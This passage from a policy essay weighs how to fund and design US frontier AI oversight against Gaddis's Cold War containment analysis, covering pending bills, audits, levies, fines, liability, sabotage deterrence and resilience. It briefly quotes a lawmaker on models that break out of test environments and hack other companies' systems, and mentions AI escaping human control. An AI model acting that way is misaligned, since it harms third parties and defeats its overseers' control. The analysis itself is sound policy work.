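Leffler objects that Gaddis exaggerates the changes. In his account, American officials wanted a preponderance of power from the start of the Cold War and interpreted events through shared "core values". NSC-68 called for far more money to pursue existing goals. He also thinks opponents of the main policies never offered a coherent alternative.

Fordham concedes part of this. He finds almost no disagreement within the Truman administration in 1949 and 1950 about containing the Soviet Union and rebuilding Western Europe. But Pace, Nourse and Johnson had an alternative, which was to accept more military risk to avoid deficits, and it was the government's policy until early 1950. Officials who shared a goal still disagreed about what to give up for it. Gaddis's distinction is mainly about means and priorities, so continuity of aims does not refute it, though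 it does make the swings look smaller.

Gaddis later moved some way toward Leffler's position. In his Hoover Institution essay, he says he wrote the book in the late 1970s and early 1980s, after Vietnam and as détente was collapsing, when American policy seemed in disarray. He now thinks that mood led him to see more discontinuity than there was. Both kinds of administration wanted to persuade Soviet leaders to change their view of the world, without appeasing them or going to war. Gaddis calls this shared purpose a "ballast" that steadied policy as methods changed.

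He also thinks he gave too little credit to how the United States worked with its allies. The country gained enormous power after 1945 but met surprisingly little resistance, partly because the Marshall Plan and the rebuilding of Germany and Japan also served other countries' interests. Allied cooperation was a large part of the means available for containment, and defense budgets do not measure it.

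### The limit on every administration

Gaddis's last revision concerns the distrust of big government, which he had discussed in the book mainly as a worry of Truman before 1950 and of Eisenhower. The political scientist Aaron Friedberg argues in *In the Shadow of the Garrison State* (2000) that it limited every administration, including those that believed means could expand. According to the Hoover Institution essay, Friedberg found that this distrust kept presidents from mobilizing the whole economy and forced them to rely on private companies. Competition among those companies produced new technology that the centrally planned Soviet economy could not match. So a limit that NSC-68 treated mostly as an obstacle may have helped the country get more for its money.

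Tax figures are consistent with Friedberg's argument. The *Introduction to the Historical Tables* puts federal receipts at 14.2 percent of GDP in 1950 and between 15 and 20 percent for nearly sixty years afterwards, including under Eisenhower, Johnson and Reagan. The country was physically able to spend far more, since defense alone had taken 37 percent of GDP in 1944.

The range still left presidents some room, since five percent of GDP was about the size of the whole defense budget in 1950 or 1979. Low taxes also don't prove distrust, because a government that sees no need for more money has no reason to raise them. But with a stable tax share, other programs increasingly competed with defense. Between 1953 and 1976 defense fell by almost 9 percentage points of GDP, while pensions, health care and other payments for individuals rose by about 7.

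## Funding AI oversight to match its ambitions

Members of Congress now face a similar choice over AI. In late 2026 they put forward three proposals to supervise frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models. Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026) found in *The strongest AI bills yet* that each proposal would set up a new regulator in the Commerce Department, create a system for evaluating advanced models and let the government block dangerous ones.

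The department already has a small testing body, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). In June 2026, *Frequently Asked Questions Great American AI Act*, from the Office of Congresswoman Lori Trahan, put CAISI's yearly appropriation at $15 million. Its legal position is also weak. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick created it, according to the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill*, so a later secretary could presumably close it without Congress. To keep the broad aims of the three proposals, Congress will have to provide much more than this.

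### What the bills would require of a regulator

The July version of the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) would create an under secretary of commerce for AI security. That official would have 180 days to write rules for companies' safety plans, licensing private assessors, and deciding which changes to a model are big enough to need a new risk assessment. After that, the office would have to review all developers' reports of serious safety incidents. It would also review summaries, normally submitted every three months, of the risks from models that companies use internally.

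Under the bill, a large developer would hire an auditor each year to check whether it was following its own safety plan. The largest developers, with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over three years, would also hire a licensed "independent verification organization" to judge whether the plan was good enough. These organizations would report at least twice a year. If five companies fell under all of these rules, the regulator would receive about 20 risk summaries, 5 audit reports and 10 assessments a year, plus any incident reports.

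That is not much paperwork, but judging it takes expertise. Before licensing a verification organization, the under secretary would have to find that every element of its testing plan was adequate. An office could hardly do that without people who were nearly able to do the testing themselves. Outside verification therefore reduces the government's need for labor much more than its need for expertise.

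The commerce secretary could also suspend a model that posed an imminent catastrophic risk. A provisional order would last up to 45 days and a final order 90 days, and each renewal would require a new finding based on current facts. Suspending a model for a year would therefore take a provisional order, a final order and three renewals. If the company asked for a hearing, the department would have to decide within 30 days and show adequate evidence for the order. Without technical staff, the secretary could suspend a model for a few weeks but would struggle to justify keeping it suspended for a year.

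The July text provides no hiring powers, and its only funding is registration fees, which would cover the cost of the registration system itself. An earlier and much longer draft, the Great American AI Act, would have authorized $100 million a year for CAISI and let it pay technical experts more than the ordinary federal pay scale allows, according to Trahan's office. The office called the $100 million an order of magnitude more than the current budget, though it is closer to seven times.

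The omission may matter less than it seems, because an authorization only permits spending. Congress approves the money separately each year and could fund the new office without an authorization. But a plan without a cost estimate can stall, as NSC-68 did at first.

Trahan has since revised the FRONTIER Act. Hashim and colleagues call the new version the least prescriptive of the three proposals because it sets no binding federal safety standards.

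Senator Adam Schiff introduced the MONITOR Act on December 3, according to Targeted News Service. The bill would require companies to get government approval before releasing an advanced model. Hashim and colleagues describe this requirement as formalizing the Trump administration's current approach. Independent verification organizations would test the models. Three months earlier, in *With AI Rapidly Evolving, Congress Cannot Afford to Sit on its Hands*, Schiff (2026) had praised the idea of placing "truly independent monitors" inside AI companies.

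Under an approval system, companies set the regulator's workload because every new model needs a decision. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) makes this point about another proposal's testing requirement, which it says "binds in proportion to CAISI's capacity". An understaffed office would have to delay releases or approve them with little checking. Delay is safer, but companies and their customers would complain loudly about it, while few people would notice a careless approval until something went wrong.

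The SAFE AI Act, still a discussion draft, would need the most staff. Government evaluators would work inside the companies and test models before they were released or used internally. Models would have to meet government safety standards, and the commerce secretary could block a release. CAISI could also require companies to limit how fast their models' capabilities grew. To enforce such a limit, someone would have to keep measuring capabilities inside each company, including between releases. The draft would also make developers liable for some of their models' unintended actions, and courts would enforce that liability more than inspectors would.

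*Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs, 2026) proposes safety frameworks, incident reporting, civil penalties and emergency powers, but gives no budget or staffing figure. Don Beyer, one of the three sponsors, said they were still seeking advice on the text, so there is time to add both.

### Audits at the developers' expense

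A government can also pass part of the cost to the companies it supervises. Illinois did this in a law its governor signed in July 2026. Morrison Foerster (2026), in *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*, describes it as the first state law to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers, beginning in 2028. The developer must arrange the audit, so the state does not need its own inspectors for that work.

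If five developers each needed a $5 million outside audit every year, they would together spend $25 million annually, more than CAISI's whole appropriation, and no legislature would have to approve the money. Like Kennan's reliance on allies, this shifts the cost to others without reducing it. The state would still have to decide what counts as a proper audit, read the results and take violators to court.

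The company chooses and pays its own examiner, which is an obvious weakness. In 2000 the energy company Enron paid its auditor, Arthur Andersen, about $25 million for auditing and $27 million for other services. Andersen approved accounts that hid much of Enron's debt, and Enron collapsed the next year. The July text of the FRONTIER Act would prevent the crudest versions of this problem by barring a developer and its auditor from having a financial interest in each other and barring fees that depend on the result. But an auditor who hopes for next year's contract would still have a reason to be lenient.

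Supporters of private verification expect competition to help. Andrew Freedman, who runs Fathom, an organization that promotes this model, argued in a statement carried by Capitol Releases for "a competitive market of independent verifiers who are accountable for real-world outcomes". The July text only partly provides that accountability. The regulator could revoke a verifier's license if the models it had approved turned out to be unsafe. But victims of a catastrophe could sue the verifier only for willful misconduct that caused death or serious injury, and would have to prove it by clear and convincing evidence. This protection may attract firms that could never insure themselves against a catastrophe, but it may also make them less careful.

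Competition among verifiers could also make things worse, since developers would be the customers and might prefer a lenient verifier. The regulator could avoid this by assigning each developer a verifier and paying the verifiers from a common fund. Developers would still bear the cost, but they could no longer reward a favorable report with another contract.

### What a levy would raise

A levy on the industry could pay for such a fund and for the regulator's own staff. According to *Fears over $828 billion AI capex spending spree* (Fortune, 2026), the four largest companies plan 2026 capital spending of about $220 billion (Amazon), up to $205 billion (Alphabet), about $170 billion (Microsoft) and up to $145 billion (Meta). These plans total up to $740 billion, and a levy of 0.1 percent on that amount would raise $740 million, about 49 times CAISI's $15 million.

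The last column of the table assumes that each member of staff costs $500,000 a year, including computing time and overhead.

| Yearly budget | Share of the four companies' capital spending | Staff it could support |
|---|---|---|
| $15 million (CAISI's appropriation) | 0.002% | 30 |
| $100 million (Great American AI Act) | 0.014% | 200 |
| $740 million (0.1 percent levy) | 0.1% | 1,480 |

The Institute for Security and Technology counts roughly five frontier companies. If a regulator placed 20 evaluators in each and employed 50 more people to write rules, license verifiers and read reports, it would need 150 people and $75 million a year. CAISI's appropriation would cover a fifth of that. The earlier draft's $100 million would cover all of it, and the levy would cover it almost ten times over. Large experiments could raise computing costs far above this estimate, but even if each person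 cost $2 million a year, the total would be $300 million, which the levy would still cover.

Capital spending is a convenient measure of the industry's size but a poor tax base. Some of Amazon's capital spending goes to warehouses, and OpenAI and Anthropic rent much of their computing power, so those two would pay only through higher prices. A levy on what developers spend to build, test and secure their models would be better targeted. The July text of the FRONTIER Act already defines "AI-related development expenditures" and uses them to decide which companies it covers, so Congress would not have to define a new tax base. Either levy would raise less money during a slump, but the models already in use would need just as much supervision.

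NSC-68's claim that means can grow holds for AI oversight funding, since the sums are tiny compared with what the industry spends. Eisenhower's worry about what the public would bear is also weaker, because a levy of this size falls on a few very rich companies. Hashim and colleagues report a poll in which voters wanted the next president to back an AI slowdown. Wanting a slowdown is not the same as supporting a particular regulator, but the poll suggests that voters are unlikely to be the main obstacle to funding one.

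### Staff, legal access and time

Money can only partly solve the staffing problem. The ordinary federal pay scale stops a little below $200,000 a year, and AI companies pay experienced researchers several times that. The special pay powers in the Great American AI Act would therefore have been as valuable as its $100 million. But higher pay mostly moves people who already have the skills, and training more takes years. A good evaluator who leaves a company's safety team for the regulator strengthens public oversight but weakens the company's own.

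Demand for these people is also rising. Illinois will need auditors for 2028, and all three federal proposals depend on evaluators of some kind. The SI Force, a White House group, has told frontier developers to hire outside safety auditors by December 31, 2026, according to Hashim and colleagues.

The rules on independence further reduce the supply of verifiers. Under the FRONTIER Act's July text, a verification organization would have to show that it was independent of the AI industry and had technically qualified staff. Many of the best-qualified people have worked in that industry, and some still own shares in their old employers. The sponsors seem to have expected a shortage, because the text requires a yearly government report on how many licensed verifiers exist and whether they can meet demand.

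The shortage of experts affects who should do the testing. Trahan's office argued that private verifiers are "inherently more agile than a federal regulator". The Institute for Security and Technology thinks that with so few companies to examine, a government team could be faster and more independent than a private market built from nothing. The institute has the better argument for the next few years. A single team would see every company's models and could apply what it learned from one to the next, while competing firms would divide a small number of experts among them. But the government would probably fail to hire that team without special powers over pay.

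Legal access requires a vote in Congress but almost no money. Without a right of entry, even a regulator with $740 million would see only what companies chose to show it. Under the July text, auditors would have access to a developer's records, staff and systems, but the developer could forbid them to copy documents or take notes. The government would depend mostly on the auditors' reports, although it could demand the material supporting a verifier's assessment. Evaluators working inside the companies, as the SAFE draft proposes, would see far more.

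Congress could therefore expand access faster than any other means, if its members could agree to do so. The three proposals have only one Republican sponsor among them, on the SAFE draft.

Time is harder to expand than funding. The SAFE draft would give the commerce secretary emergency powers almost immediately, but Hashim and colleagues say its biggest problem is that most of its other measures would take 18 months to start. If Congress passed the draft in July 2027, those measures would begin in January 2029.

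The FRONTIER Act would not necessarily be quicker. Annual audits and registration would start a year after the bill became law. The July text gives the regulator 180 days to write the licensing rules for verifiers. Developers would not have to hire a verifier until a year after the regulator licensed the first one with room for a client, so the duty would never start if no qualified organization applied. Even if the regulator issued the first such license on the day it finished the rules, the duty could start about 18 months after the bill became law, and the first assessment might not arrive until six months after that.

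The current Congress also ends in early January, and any bill it has not passed by then lapses. Schiff would then have to reintroduce the MONITOR Act a month after first proposing it.

A larger budget would shorten some of these delays. Congress could give CAISI more money and hiring powers now, before it settles the regulator's duties, so that trained people are ready when a law takes effect. More money would be less certain to speed up the science of testing. Freedman, arguing for private verifiers, also said that AI is hard to measure and moves faster than any law. Congress could fund more research, but that research might not produce a dependable test for a given danger before companies release the models that pose it.

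### The case against a larger regulator

Beyond paying any levy, companies would bear the cost of preparing documents, answering auditors, following state laws and perhaps delaying products. Londono (2026), in *The Good, the Bad, and the Uncertain in Senator Cantwell's Frontier AI*, warns on behalf of the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, that a patchwork of rules is costly and confusing. He wants one federal law that overrides the states. The July FRONTIER Act would have blocked new state rules on audits, incident reports and risk disclosures, but none of the current proposals overrides stronger state laws, and Jacobs calls hers "a floor – not a ceiling".

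Londono complains about overlapping rules. A well-funded federal regulator could reduce the overlap if states chose to accept its audits instead of ordering their own, but Congress would have trouble forcing them to while the federal body was still so small. Gizmodo's *New bipartisan legislation takes a big step forward in restricting state regulation* quotes J.B. Branch of the consumer group Public Citizen, who objected that the Great American AI Act would push states aside in favor of federal testing and oversight systems "that do not yet exist".

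NetChoice, a technology industry group, told the Washington Examiner that the same draft's audits and data sharing could put trade secrets at risk. The concern is reasonable, since a body that examined every leading company would be an attractive target for spies. Redactions and on-site reviews lower the risk but make the examination less thorough. A bigger budget would help because the regulator could afford secure facilities and would not need to share sensitive material with private contractors.

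Industry influence is a more serious objection. A regulator that is funded by a levy, hires from the companies and loses staff back to them may come to share their view of what is reasonable. The companies also try to shape the law itself. In *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, Hashim (2026) examined a leaked draft bill that Anthropic had been circulating to lawmakers. He judged it much weaker than the FRONTIER Act and thought it might make it legally harder to block a dangerous model than it is now.

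An underfunded regulator with 30 people has to rely on what companies tell it and on auditors they pay, so it is probably easier for them to influence than one that can run its own tests. Congress could reduce this influence by fixing the levy in law, so that companies could not bargain over it with the regulator each year, and by making officials wait before taking jobs in the industry. The waiting period would deter some of the experts the office most needs.

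The last objection is that mandates grow with budgets. The Bureau of the Budget raised the same objection to NSC-68, and American guarantees did multiply after rearmament. An AI regulator with spare money and ambitious staff could also find new things to supervise. The July FRONTIER Act contains one safeguard against this. The under secretary could raise the thresholds that decide which models and developers the law covers but could not lower them, so only Congress could extend the law to smaller developers.

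The regulator's workload could grow even if the rules stay the same. The bill covers models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations, and more companies will pass that mark as computing gets cheaper. The most ambitious part of the SAFE draft, a duty to control how fast AI capabilities grow, has no comparable limit and could justify almost any amount of monitoring. Congress could require a vote on each new duty and fund it at the same time, but the regulator would then have to wait for Congress before it could act on a dangerous practice that the law did not mention.

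## Narrowing AI rules or relying on penalties

If Congress will not pay for a regulator large enough for these duties, it can either shorten the list of companies or dangers that the government supervises, or keep the same list and use a cheaper method, such as heavy fines for the few companies caught breaking the rules. People often confuse the two because both save money, but they fail for different reasons, as they did in containment. Narrowing the list fails if a neglected risk turns out to be serious, while a cheaper method fails if companies do not respond to it.

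### Exempting smaller developers

New York narrowed its AI rules by developer size in the RAISE Act, which takes effect on January 1, 2027. The act applies to developers that train a model with more than 10^26 computing operations. All of them must publish a transparency report on a new model. Only "large frontier developers", which had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year, have the heaviest duties, such as publishing a safety framework (Davis Polk, 2026). IRMI's *The New York Responsible Artificial Intelligence Safety and Education (RAISE)* notes that affiliates' revenue counts too, so a large company cannot avoid these duties by moving its AI work into a small subsidiary.

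Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California* describes how a 2026 amendment replaced the legislature's original threshold, which was based on computing, with the revenue threshold California already used. Spending on computing is a rough guide to how capable a company's models are, while revenue is a better guide to how easily it can pay for lawyers and safety staff. The two usually rise together, but a startup can spend its investors' money for years before it sells anything. Safe Superintelligence, co-founded by OpenAI's former chief scientist, raised about $2 billion in 2025 without a product on the market. A company like that could train a very capable model and owe New York only the lighter duties.

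The revenue test also uses the previous calendar year's revenue, so a developer that earned $400 million in 2027 and $4 billion in 2028 would not count as large until January 2029. By then it might have released several generations of models.

The law does not cover companies that only build products on other developers' models, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). This exemption is mostly sensible, because there are thousands of such companies and few could test the underlying model. But a company that gives someone else's model access to bank accounts or laboratory equipment can create a danger that the original developer never tested for.

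For now the exemption probably leaves a small gap, because few companies without large revenues can afford to train a leading model. The gap will widen as computing gets cheaper.

### Disclosure in place of safety duties

In 2024 California's legislature passed SB 1047, which would have required anyone who spent more than $100 million training a very large model to take reasonable care to prevent critical harm, such as mass casualties or at least $500 million in damage from a cyberattack. The developer would also have needed a way to shut the model down and, from 2026, a yearly outside audit.

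Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill, writing that its focus on the largest and most expensive models could give the public "a false sense of security", since smaller, specialized models might be just as dangerous. A year later he signed SB 53, which also puts its main duties on the largest developers and so did little about his stated objection. The state instead asked less of the companies. A large developer must publish and follow a framework explaining how it assesses and limits catastrophic risks, and must report critical safety incidents, normally within 15 days. SB 53 also protects whistleblowers, but it has no general duty of care, required audit or shutdown rule.

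Disclosure is much cheaper for the state, because no official has to decide whether a model is safe enough to release. Journalists, researchers and customers can read the frameworks and complain about weak ones at no public expense. But California can punish a developer for lying about its plan or breaking it, not for having a poor one. The law may even encourage vagueness, since it is easier to show that a company broke a promise to run a specific test by a specific date than a promise to consider appropriate testing.

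### Postponed duties and a withdrawn promise

In July 2026, the European Union amended its AI Act to postpone the duties for high-risk systems. The date for systems such as those used in hiring and lending moved from August 2026 to December 2027, and the date for AI built into regulated products moved from August 2027 to August 2028. In the meantime, people turned down for a job or loan by such a system lack the protection of the Act's requirements for testing and human oversight. Many systems already on the market by the new dates can stay there without meeting these requirements unless their makers change them significantly.

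A company can also narrow its own commitments. Anthropic's 2023 Responsible Scaling Policy committed it to pause the development of more capable models if its safeguards fell behind. In February 2026 Anthropic dropped the commitment to pause unilaterally. It argued that if one careful developer stopped while others carried on, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace, and the world might end up less safe. It also said that tests for dangerous capabilities often gave unclear results, and that one company could not achieve some of the strongest safeguards without help from governments. It committed instead to publishing safety goals and regular risk reports, and said it would delay development if it was leading the field and thought the risk of catastrophe was significant.

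Chris Painter of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, had read an early draft. He worried that without sharp thresholds the danger could rise gradually and never set off an alarm. In November 2026 the Center for AI Safety cited the change when it organized a public statement calling Anthropic "not a safe AI company".

Anthropic's argument about its rivals is partly reasonable, because one developer's pause would not stop the others. The earlier policy also let Anthropic lower its safeguards if a competitor passed the same danger threshold without them, so the company gave up less than the headlines suggested. But a promise to pause matters most when a company has strong reasons not to pause, and a company with close competitors nearly always does. Under the new policy, outsiders can read about a growing risk, but no particular finding obliges Anthropic to stop while it is behind or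 level with its rivals.

### How a large fine can replace inspections

The economist Gary Becker set out the standard argument for penalties in a 1968 paper on crime and punishment. Suppose a company gains B by breaking a rule and pays a fine F with probability p. Its expected penalty is pF, so a company that cares only about money obeys if pF is greater than B. A government can raise the expected penalty by inspecting more often, which costs money, or by raising the fine, which costs very little.

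Suppose that skipping a safety test saves each of five developers $5 million, and that a thorough inspection costs the government $2 million. If officials inspect all five every year, they spend $10 million, and any fine above $5 million is enough to deter them from skipping the test. If officials inspect only one developer, chosen at random, they spend $2 million, but the chance of getting caught falls to 20 percent, so the fine has to exceed $25 million. The rule still covers all five developers, and the government saves $8 million a year.

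New York's fines are too small for this. The RAISE Act allows fines of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. Before the amendment, the maximums were $10 million and $30 million, according to Morrison Foerster. The table shows how likely a fine would have to be for a company that disobeys to just break even.

| Gain from disobeying | $1 million fine | $3 million fine | $10 million fine | $30 million fine |
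|---|---|---|---|---|
| $200,000 | 20% | 7% | 2% | 1% |
| $1 million | 100% | 33% | 10% | 3% |
| $5 million | None high enough | None high enough | 50% | 17% |
| $20 million | None high enough | None high enough | None high enough | 67% |

Even certain detection will not deter a developer that gains more from a violation than it loses to the fine. A developer that saves $5 million and pays $1 million every time still comes out $4 million ahead. The real deterrent is somewhat weaker, because $1 million is the maximum and courts set the fine by the severity of the violation. A company with $50 billion in yearly revenue takes in $1 million about every ten minutes. AI Law Wiki's *New York RAISE Act Amendments* lists a penalty of $1,000 a day for failing to file required disclosures, and at that rate the total would take almost three years to reach $1 million.

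The amendment therefore both narrowed New York's rules and weakened their enforcement. The legislature cut the fines by 90%, although large fines might have made up for a small inspection staff.

Fines that grow with the company work better. SB 1047 would have allowed a fine of up to 10 percent of the cost of the computing used to train a model for a first violation that caused harm or an imminent threat to public safety. The EU's AI Act allows fines of up to 3 percent of worldwide revenue for developers of general-purpose models. For a company with $10 billion in revenue, the maximum is $300 million. A 2 percent chance of paying that is an expected loss of $6 million, which outweighs a gain of $5 million.

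Becker's formula leaves out some of what companies fear. A public finding that a developer broke a safety law could drive away its customers, investors and staff, so even a $1 million fine may deter more than the table suggests. But courts may demand stronger proof before imposing very large fines, which lowers p again, and a mistaken one does more damage to an innocent company. Criminologists have also generally found that the likelihood of punishment deters people more than its severity. Companies may weigh these risks more carefully than burglars do, but a manager racing to release a model may also discount a small chance of a fine several years away.

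An inspection can also find a dangerous model before its release, while the threat of a fine can only give the company a reason to look for the danger, which it may miss.

### Liability, and companies that cannot pay

Unlike a fine for breaking a rule, liability makes a company pay for the harm it causes, so the government does not have to write a rule for every danger. The victims bring the evidence to court. An article in Lawfare recommends exploring lawsuits to encourage safer practices while it is unclear whether Congress will regulate frontier AI.

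The economist Steven Shavell compared liability with safety regulation in a 1984 paper. Liability works better when companies know more about their risks than regulators do, and it is cheaper because courts get involved only after harm occurs. Regulation has the advantage when companies could not pay for the harm or might never be sued. Both arguments apply to AI developers, who know far more about their models than any government office does but could not necessarily pay for the damage from the worst accidents.

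In a 1986 paper, Shavell examined "judgment proof" companies, which have too few assets to pay for all the harm they might cause. Suppose a precaution lowers the yearly chance of a $100 billion disaster from 1 percent to 0.1 percent, preventing $900 million of expected harm a year. A company with $10 billion in assets can lose at most $10 billion, so the precaution saves it only $90 million a year in expected losses. The company would refuse to spend $200 million a year on the precaution, although society would gain $700 million. If the victims also had only an even chance of proving their case, the company would spend at most $45 million.

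The shortfall is much smaller for Microsoft or Alphabet, which could pay very large damages, than for a startup. New York's revenue threshold therefore exempts the companies that liability deters least.

Lawmakers could require developers to carry insurance, which would give insurers their own reason to inspect them. But the Institute for Law & AI's *Liability and Insurance Comments* (2025) points out that insurance depends on liability. Companies that do not expect to pay for harm have no reason to insure against it, and if the law forces them to, premiums will not track the risk. Insurers would also struggle to price a kind of disaster that has never happened.

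Another remedy is to charge companies for near misses. In a commentary on SB 1047, the Institute for Law & AI argued that developers should face consequences for limited harms too, if the circumstances suggest that a catastrophe was reasonably likely. Suppose one in a hundred such accidents turns into a $100 billion catastrophe. If courts add $1 billion to the damages for each accident, the developer pays the expected cost of the catastrophe in amounts it can afford. But a judge or jury would have to estimate the one-in-a-hundred probability from very little evidence.

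Liability rules also differ in how much a victim has to prove. Under negligence, the usual standard, the victim must show that the developer failed to take reasonable care, so the court needs some idea of what reasonable care in AI development is. Under strict liability, the developer pays whether or not it was careless. The Future of Life Institute (2026), which campaigns for tighter control of advanced AI, has drafted a model state law that would impose strict liability for catastrophic harm. Victims would not have to prove negligence, a defect or a lack of human control. Such a law would require less expertise from government, as well as less money, because the developer would decide which precautions were worth their cost and no official would have to check its decision.

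Critics say strict liability would hold back innovation. The Institute for Law & AI replies that strict liability only makes developers pay for the harm they cause, so a system that does more good than harm should still be worth building. That doesn't follow, because developers pay for all of the harm but collect only part of the benefit. A model that brings society $10 billion in benefits and $2 billion in expected harm is well worth building, but if its developer earns only $1 billion from it, full liability would stop the project. The critics' objection is weaker for catastrophes than for everyday accidents, since few products bring benefits large enough to justify a serious chance of catastrophe.

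Congress has begun to consider liability. In October 2026, Representative Lori Trahan proposed the CLAIM Act, which *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal* (Wu, 2026) describes as making it easier for third parties to sue AI developers. The SAFE AI Act draft would also protect third parties by creating liability for unintended actions. A business that buys an AI system can negotiate over who pays when it goes wrong, but an outsider who gets hurt has no contract to rely on. For example, Representative Sara Jacobs, a sponsor of the SAFE AI Act, complained of models that "break out of test environments and hack other companies' systems" (Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs). If nobody told the model to attack, the hacked company may find it hard to show under existing law whose fault the attack was, and the draft would give it someone to sue.

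The word "unintended" also limits the draft. If a terrorist asks a model for help and gets it, the model has arguably done what its user intended, so the victims might have to rely on other law. For the worst unintended actions, liability also faces the problem Shavell describes, that the responsible party may be unable to pay for the harm. However, the draft does not depend on liability alone.

### Threatening a rival's AI projects

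None of these methods reaches a foreign government's AI program. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) argues that states can restrain one another by threatening sabotage. Dan Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, Eric Schmidt used to run Google, and Alexandr Wang was then head of the data company Scale AI. They focus on superintelligence, meaning AI vastly better than humans at nearly all cognitive tasks. A state that built it first might dominate the others, and a state that lost control of it might destroy them, so rivals would have reason to stop the project in either case.

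Hendrycks and colleagues call the resulting standoff Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM, after the mutual assured destruction of the nuclear age. Governments would start with spying and covert sabotage, such as tampering with training data to degrade a model, then escalate to open cyberattacks on data centers or their power supply, missile strikes, and finally threats against targets unrelated to AI. If every government knows its rivals will do this, none should expect a bid for dominance to succeed. Hendrycks and colleagues think the great powers are already in this position, and that it can hold without lengthy treaty negotiations.

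Sabotage destroys much less than nuclear retaliation, and the potential gain is much larger, so the threat has to be far more believable. In the model used earlier for nuclear threats, a state that would gain 1,000 from superintelligence and lose 200 through sabotage is deterred only if it thinks sabotage is more than 83 percent likely. MAIM therefore depends on rivals nearly always detecting a dangerous project in time and disabling it. Such high odds are not absurd, because a government would find a cyberattack much easier to order than a nuclear war.

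*Against racing to AGI* (2025) raises three objections to deterrence through threats of sabotage, though it accepts that deterrence could be valuable if a catastrophe or a rival's decisive advantage were close. The threats could lead to military escalation, and they would probably slow AI development without halting it. If developers protected their projects well against hackers and other saboteurs, the only remaining option would be missile strikes, which would be dangerously unstable.

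*Superintelligence Strategy* has an answer to each. To limit escalation, it recommends that governments agree on what each step of escalation means, prepare better cyberattacks so that they rarely need missiles, and build data centers far from cities. It presents the standoff as a way to postpone superintelligence, not halt it permanently, while states work out how to inspect one another. It argues that protecting a project by burying its data center would take three to five times as long as building an ordinary one and push total spending into the hundreds of billions of dollars. Rivals could also sabotage the site during construction or recruit someone inside. The paper proposes formal understandings not to fortify data centers, modeled on the 1972 treaty limiting missile defenses.

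These answers address fortification better than escalation. Governments can publish an escalation ladder and still disagree about which rung they are on, particularly when a training run fails and nobody knows whether sabotage or a bug caused it. Hendrycks and colleagues consider that uncertainty useful cover for an attacker, but it could also lead a government to blame a rival for an accident.

The proposal is also vague about what should trigger an attack. *Superintelligence Strategy* treats AI that does AI research with no human involvement as the main danger sign, and distinguishes it from AI that assists human researchers. Leading developers already use AI for a growing share of their research, so the difference is one of degree, and a rival would have to judge it from outside. Inspections would help, and *Superintelligence Strategy* suggests that AI systems could one day carry them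 out without revealing a project's secrets. Yet the paper rejects a voluntary moratorium on AI development partly because nobody could verify one. Inspections that could verify which projects were dangerous would also make a treaty more practical.

Even if MAIM worked, it would cover only dangers that frighten a foreign government enough to attack. *Superintelligence Strategy* itself proposes other measures against terrorists, including controls on AI chips and tighter security for the files that contain a trained model.

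### Preparing for harm that gets through

Governments can also spend money to limit the damage. Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, want a broad set of defenses and call resilience "the most neglected component today". They expect highly capable models to remain widely available, so they doubt it will be enough to align models with their developers' intentions or keep them out of the wrong hands. *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (2024) defines resilience as a society's capacity to adapt, and distinguishes adaptation from attempts to change what AI systems can do. Building resilience could mean fixing software faster, keeping manual backups for power and water systems, or checking orders for synthetic DNA.

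The case for spending on resilience is strongest where the narrower rules leave gaps. A water utility with good security has some protection against an attack whether the attacker's model came from a large American company, an exempt startup or a laboratory abroad. That security also helps against attackers who use no AI, so the money is not wasted if forecasts about AI prove wrong. RAND adds that individuals, firms, and local and national governments can all build resilience, and cites civil defense and the preparations against terrorism after September 11, 2001, as precedents.

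Resilience is expensive, however. The United States has about 50,000 community water systems, and spending $100,000 on each would total $5 billion, more than 300 times the yearly appropriation for the government's AI testing center. Resilience reduces the work of supervising developers but adds work almost everywhere else. Towns and hospitals would bear much of the cost unless Congress made AI developers contribute.

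Time may be a bigger problem than money. Kapoor and colleagues argue that AI will transform society only as fast as people and organizations change, because institutions take years to adopt new technology. Institutions will presumably be just as slow to adopt new defenses, while a criminal with a capable model does not have to wait for a town council to approve a budget. If the harms arrive as slowly as most of the benefits, there is time to prepare, and resilience could limit much of the harm that a small regulator cannot prevent. If attackers adopt AI faster than utilities and hospitals do, someone will need to restrain the models while those institutions catch up. Kapoor and colleagues accept that slowing the pace of change can provide valuable time, though they object to treating the status quo as a goal in itself.

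Resilience also offers little protection against an AI system that escapes human control and can work around each new defense. *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* gives this risk less weight than Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang do, because it rejects the view that superintelligence would overcome every practical obstacle. The disagreement is about how powerful AI could become and how quickly, and the answer largely determines how much supervision a government could safely give up in return for better defenses.

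## What carries over from containment to AI oversight

Writers on AI often borrow from the Cold War, but nobody appears to have published work applying Gaddis's two types of containment to AI oversight. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history. They cover the early control of a new technology, rivalry between states, international institutions and domestic safety rules. None of these topics is about whether a government's budget matches its promises. The search terms Hatz lists do not include "containment", so the review could have missed work on it.

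In May 2024, the Special Competitive Studies Project (SCSP), an American think tank that Eric Schmidt founded, published *Vision for Competitiveness*, a plan for the United States to lead in AI and other technologies. Its preface calls it "inspired by the purpose, clarity, and structure of NSC-68". SCSP applied NSC-68's case for greater means to the American rivalry with China, Russia, Iran and North Korea, so a government that followed its advice might want American AI companies to move faster.

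*AI and Grand Strategy*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), is closer to the limited-means side. It raises the possibility that AI rewards "strategic parsimony" and restraint more than it rewards an arms race, but it is about American strategy in the world, not the supervision of companies.

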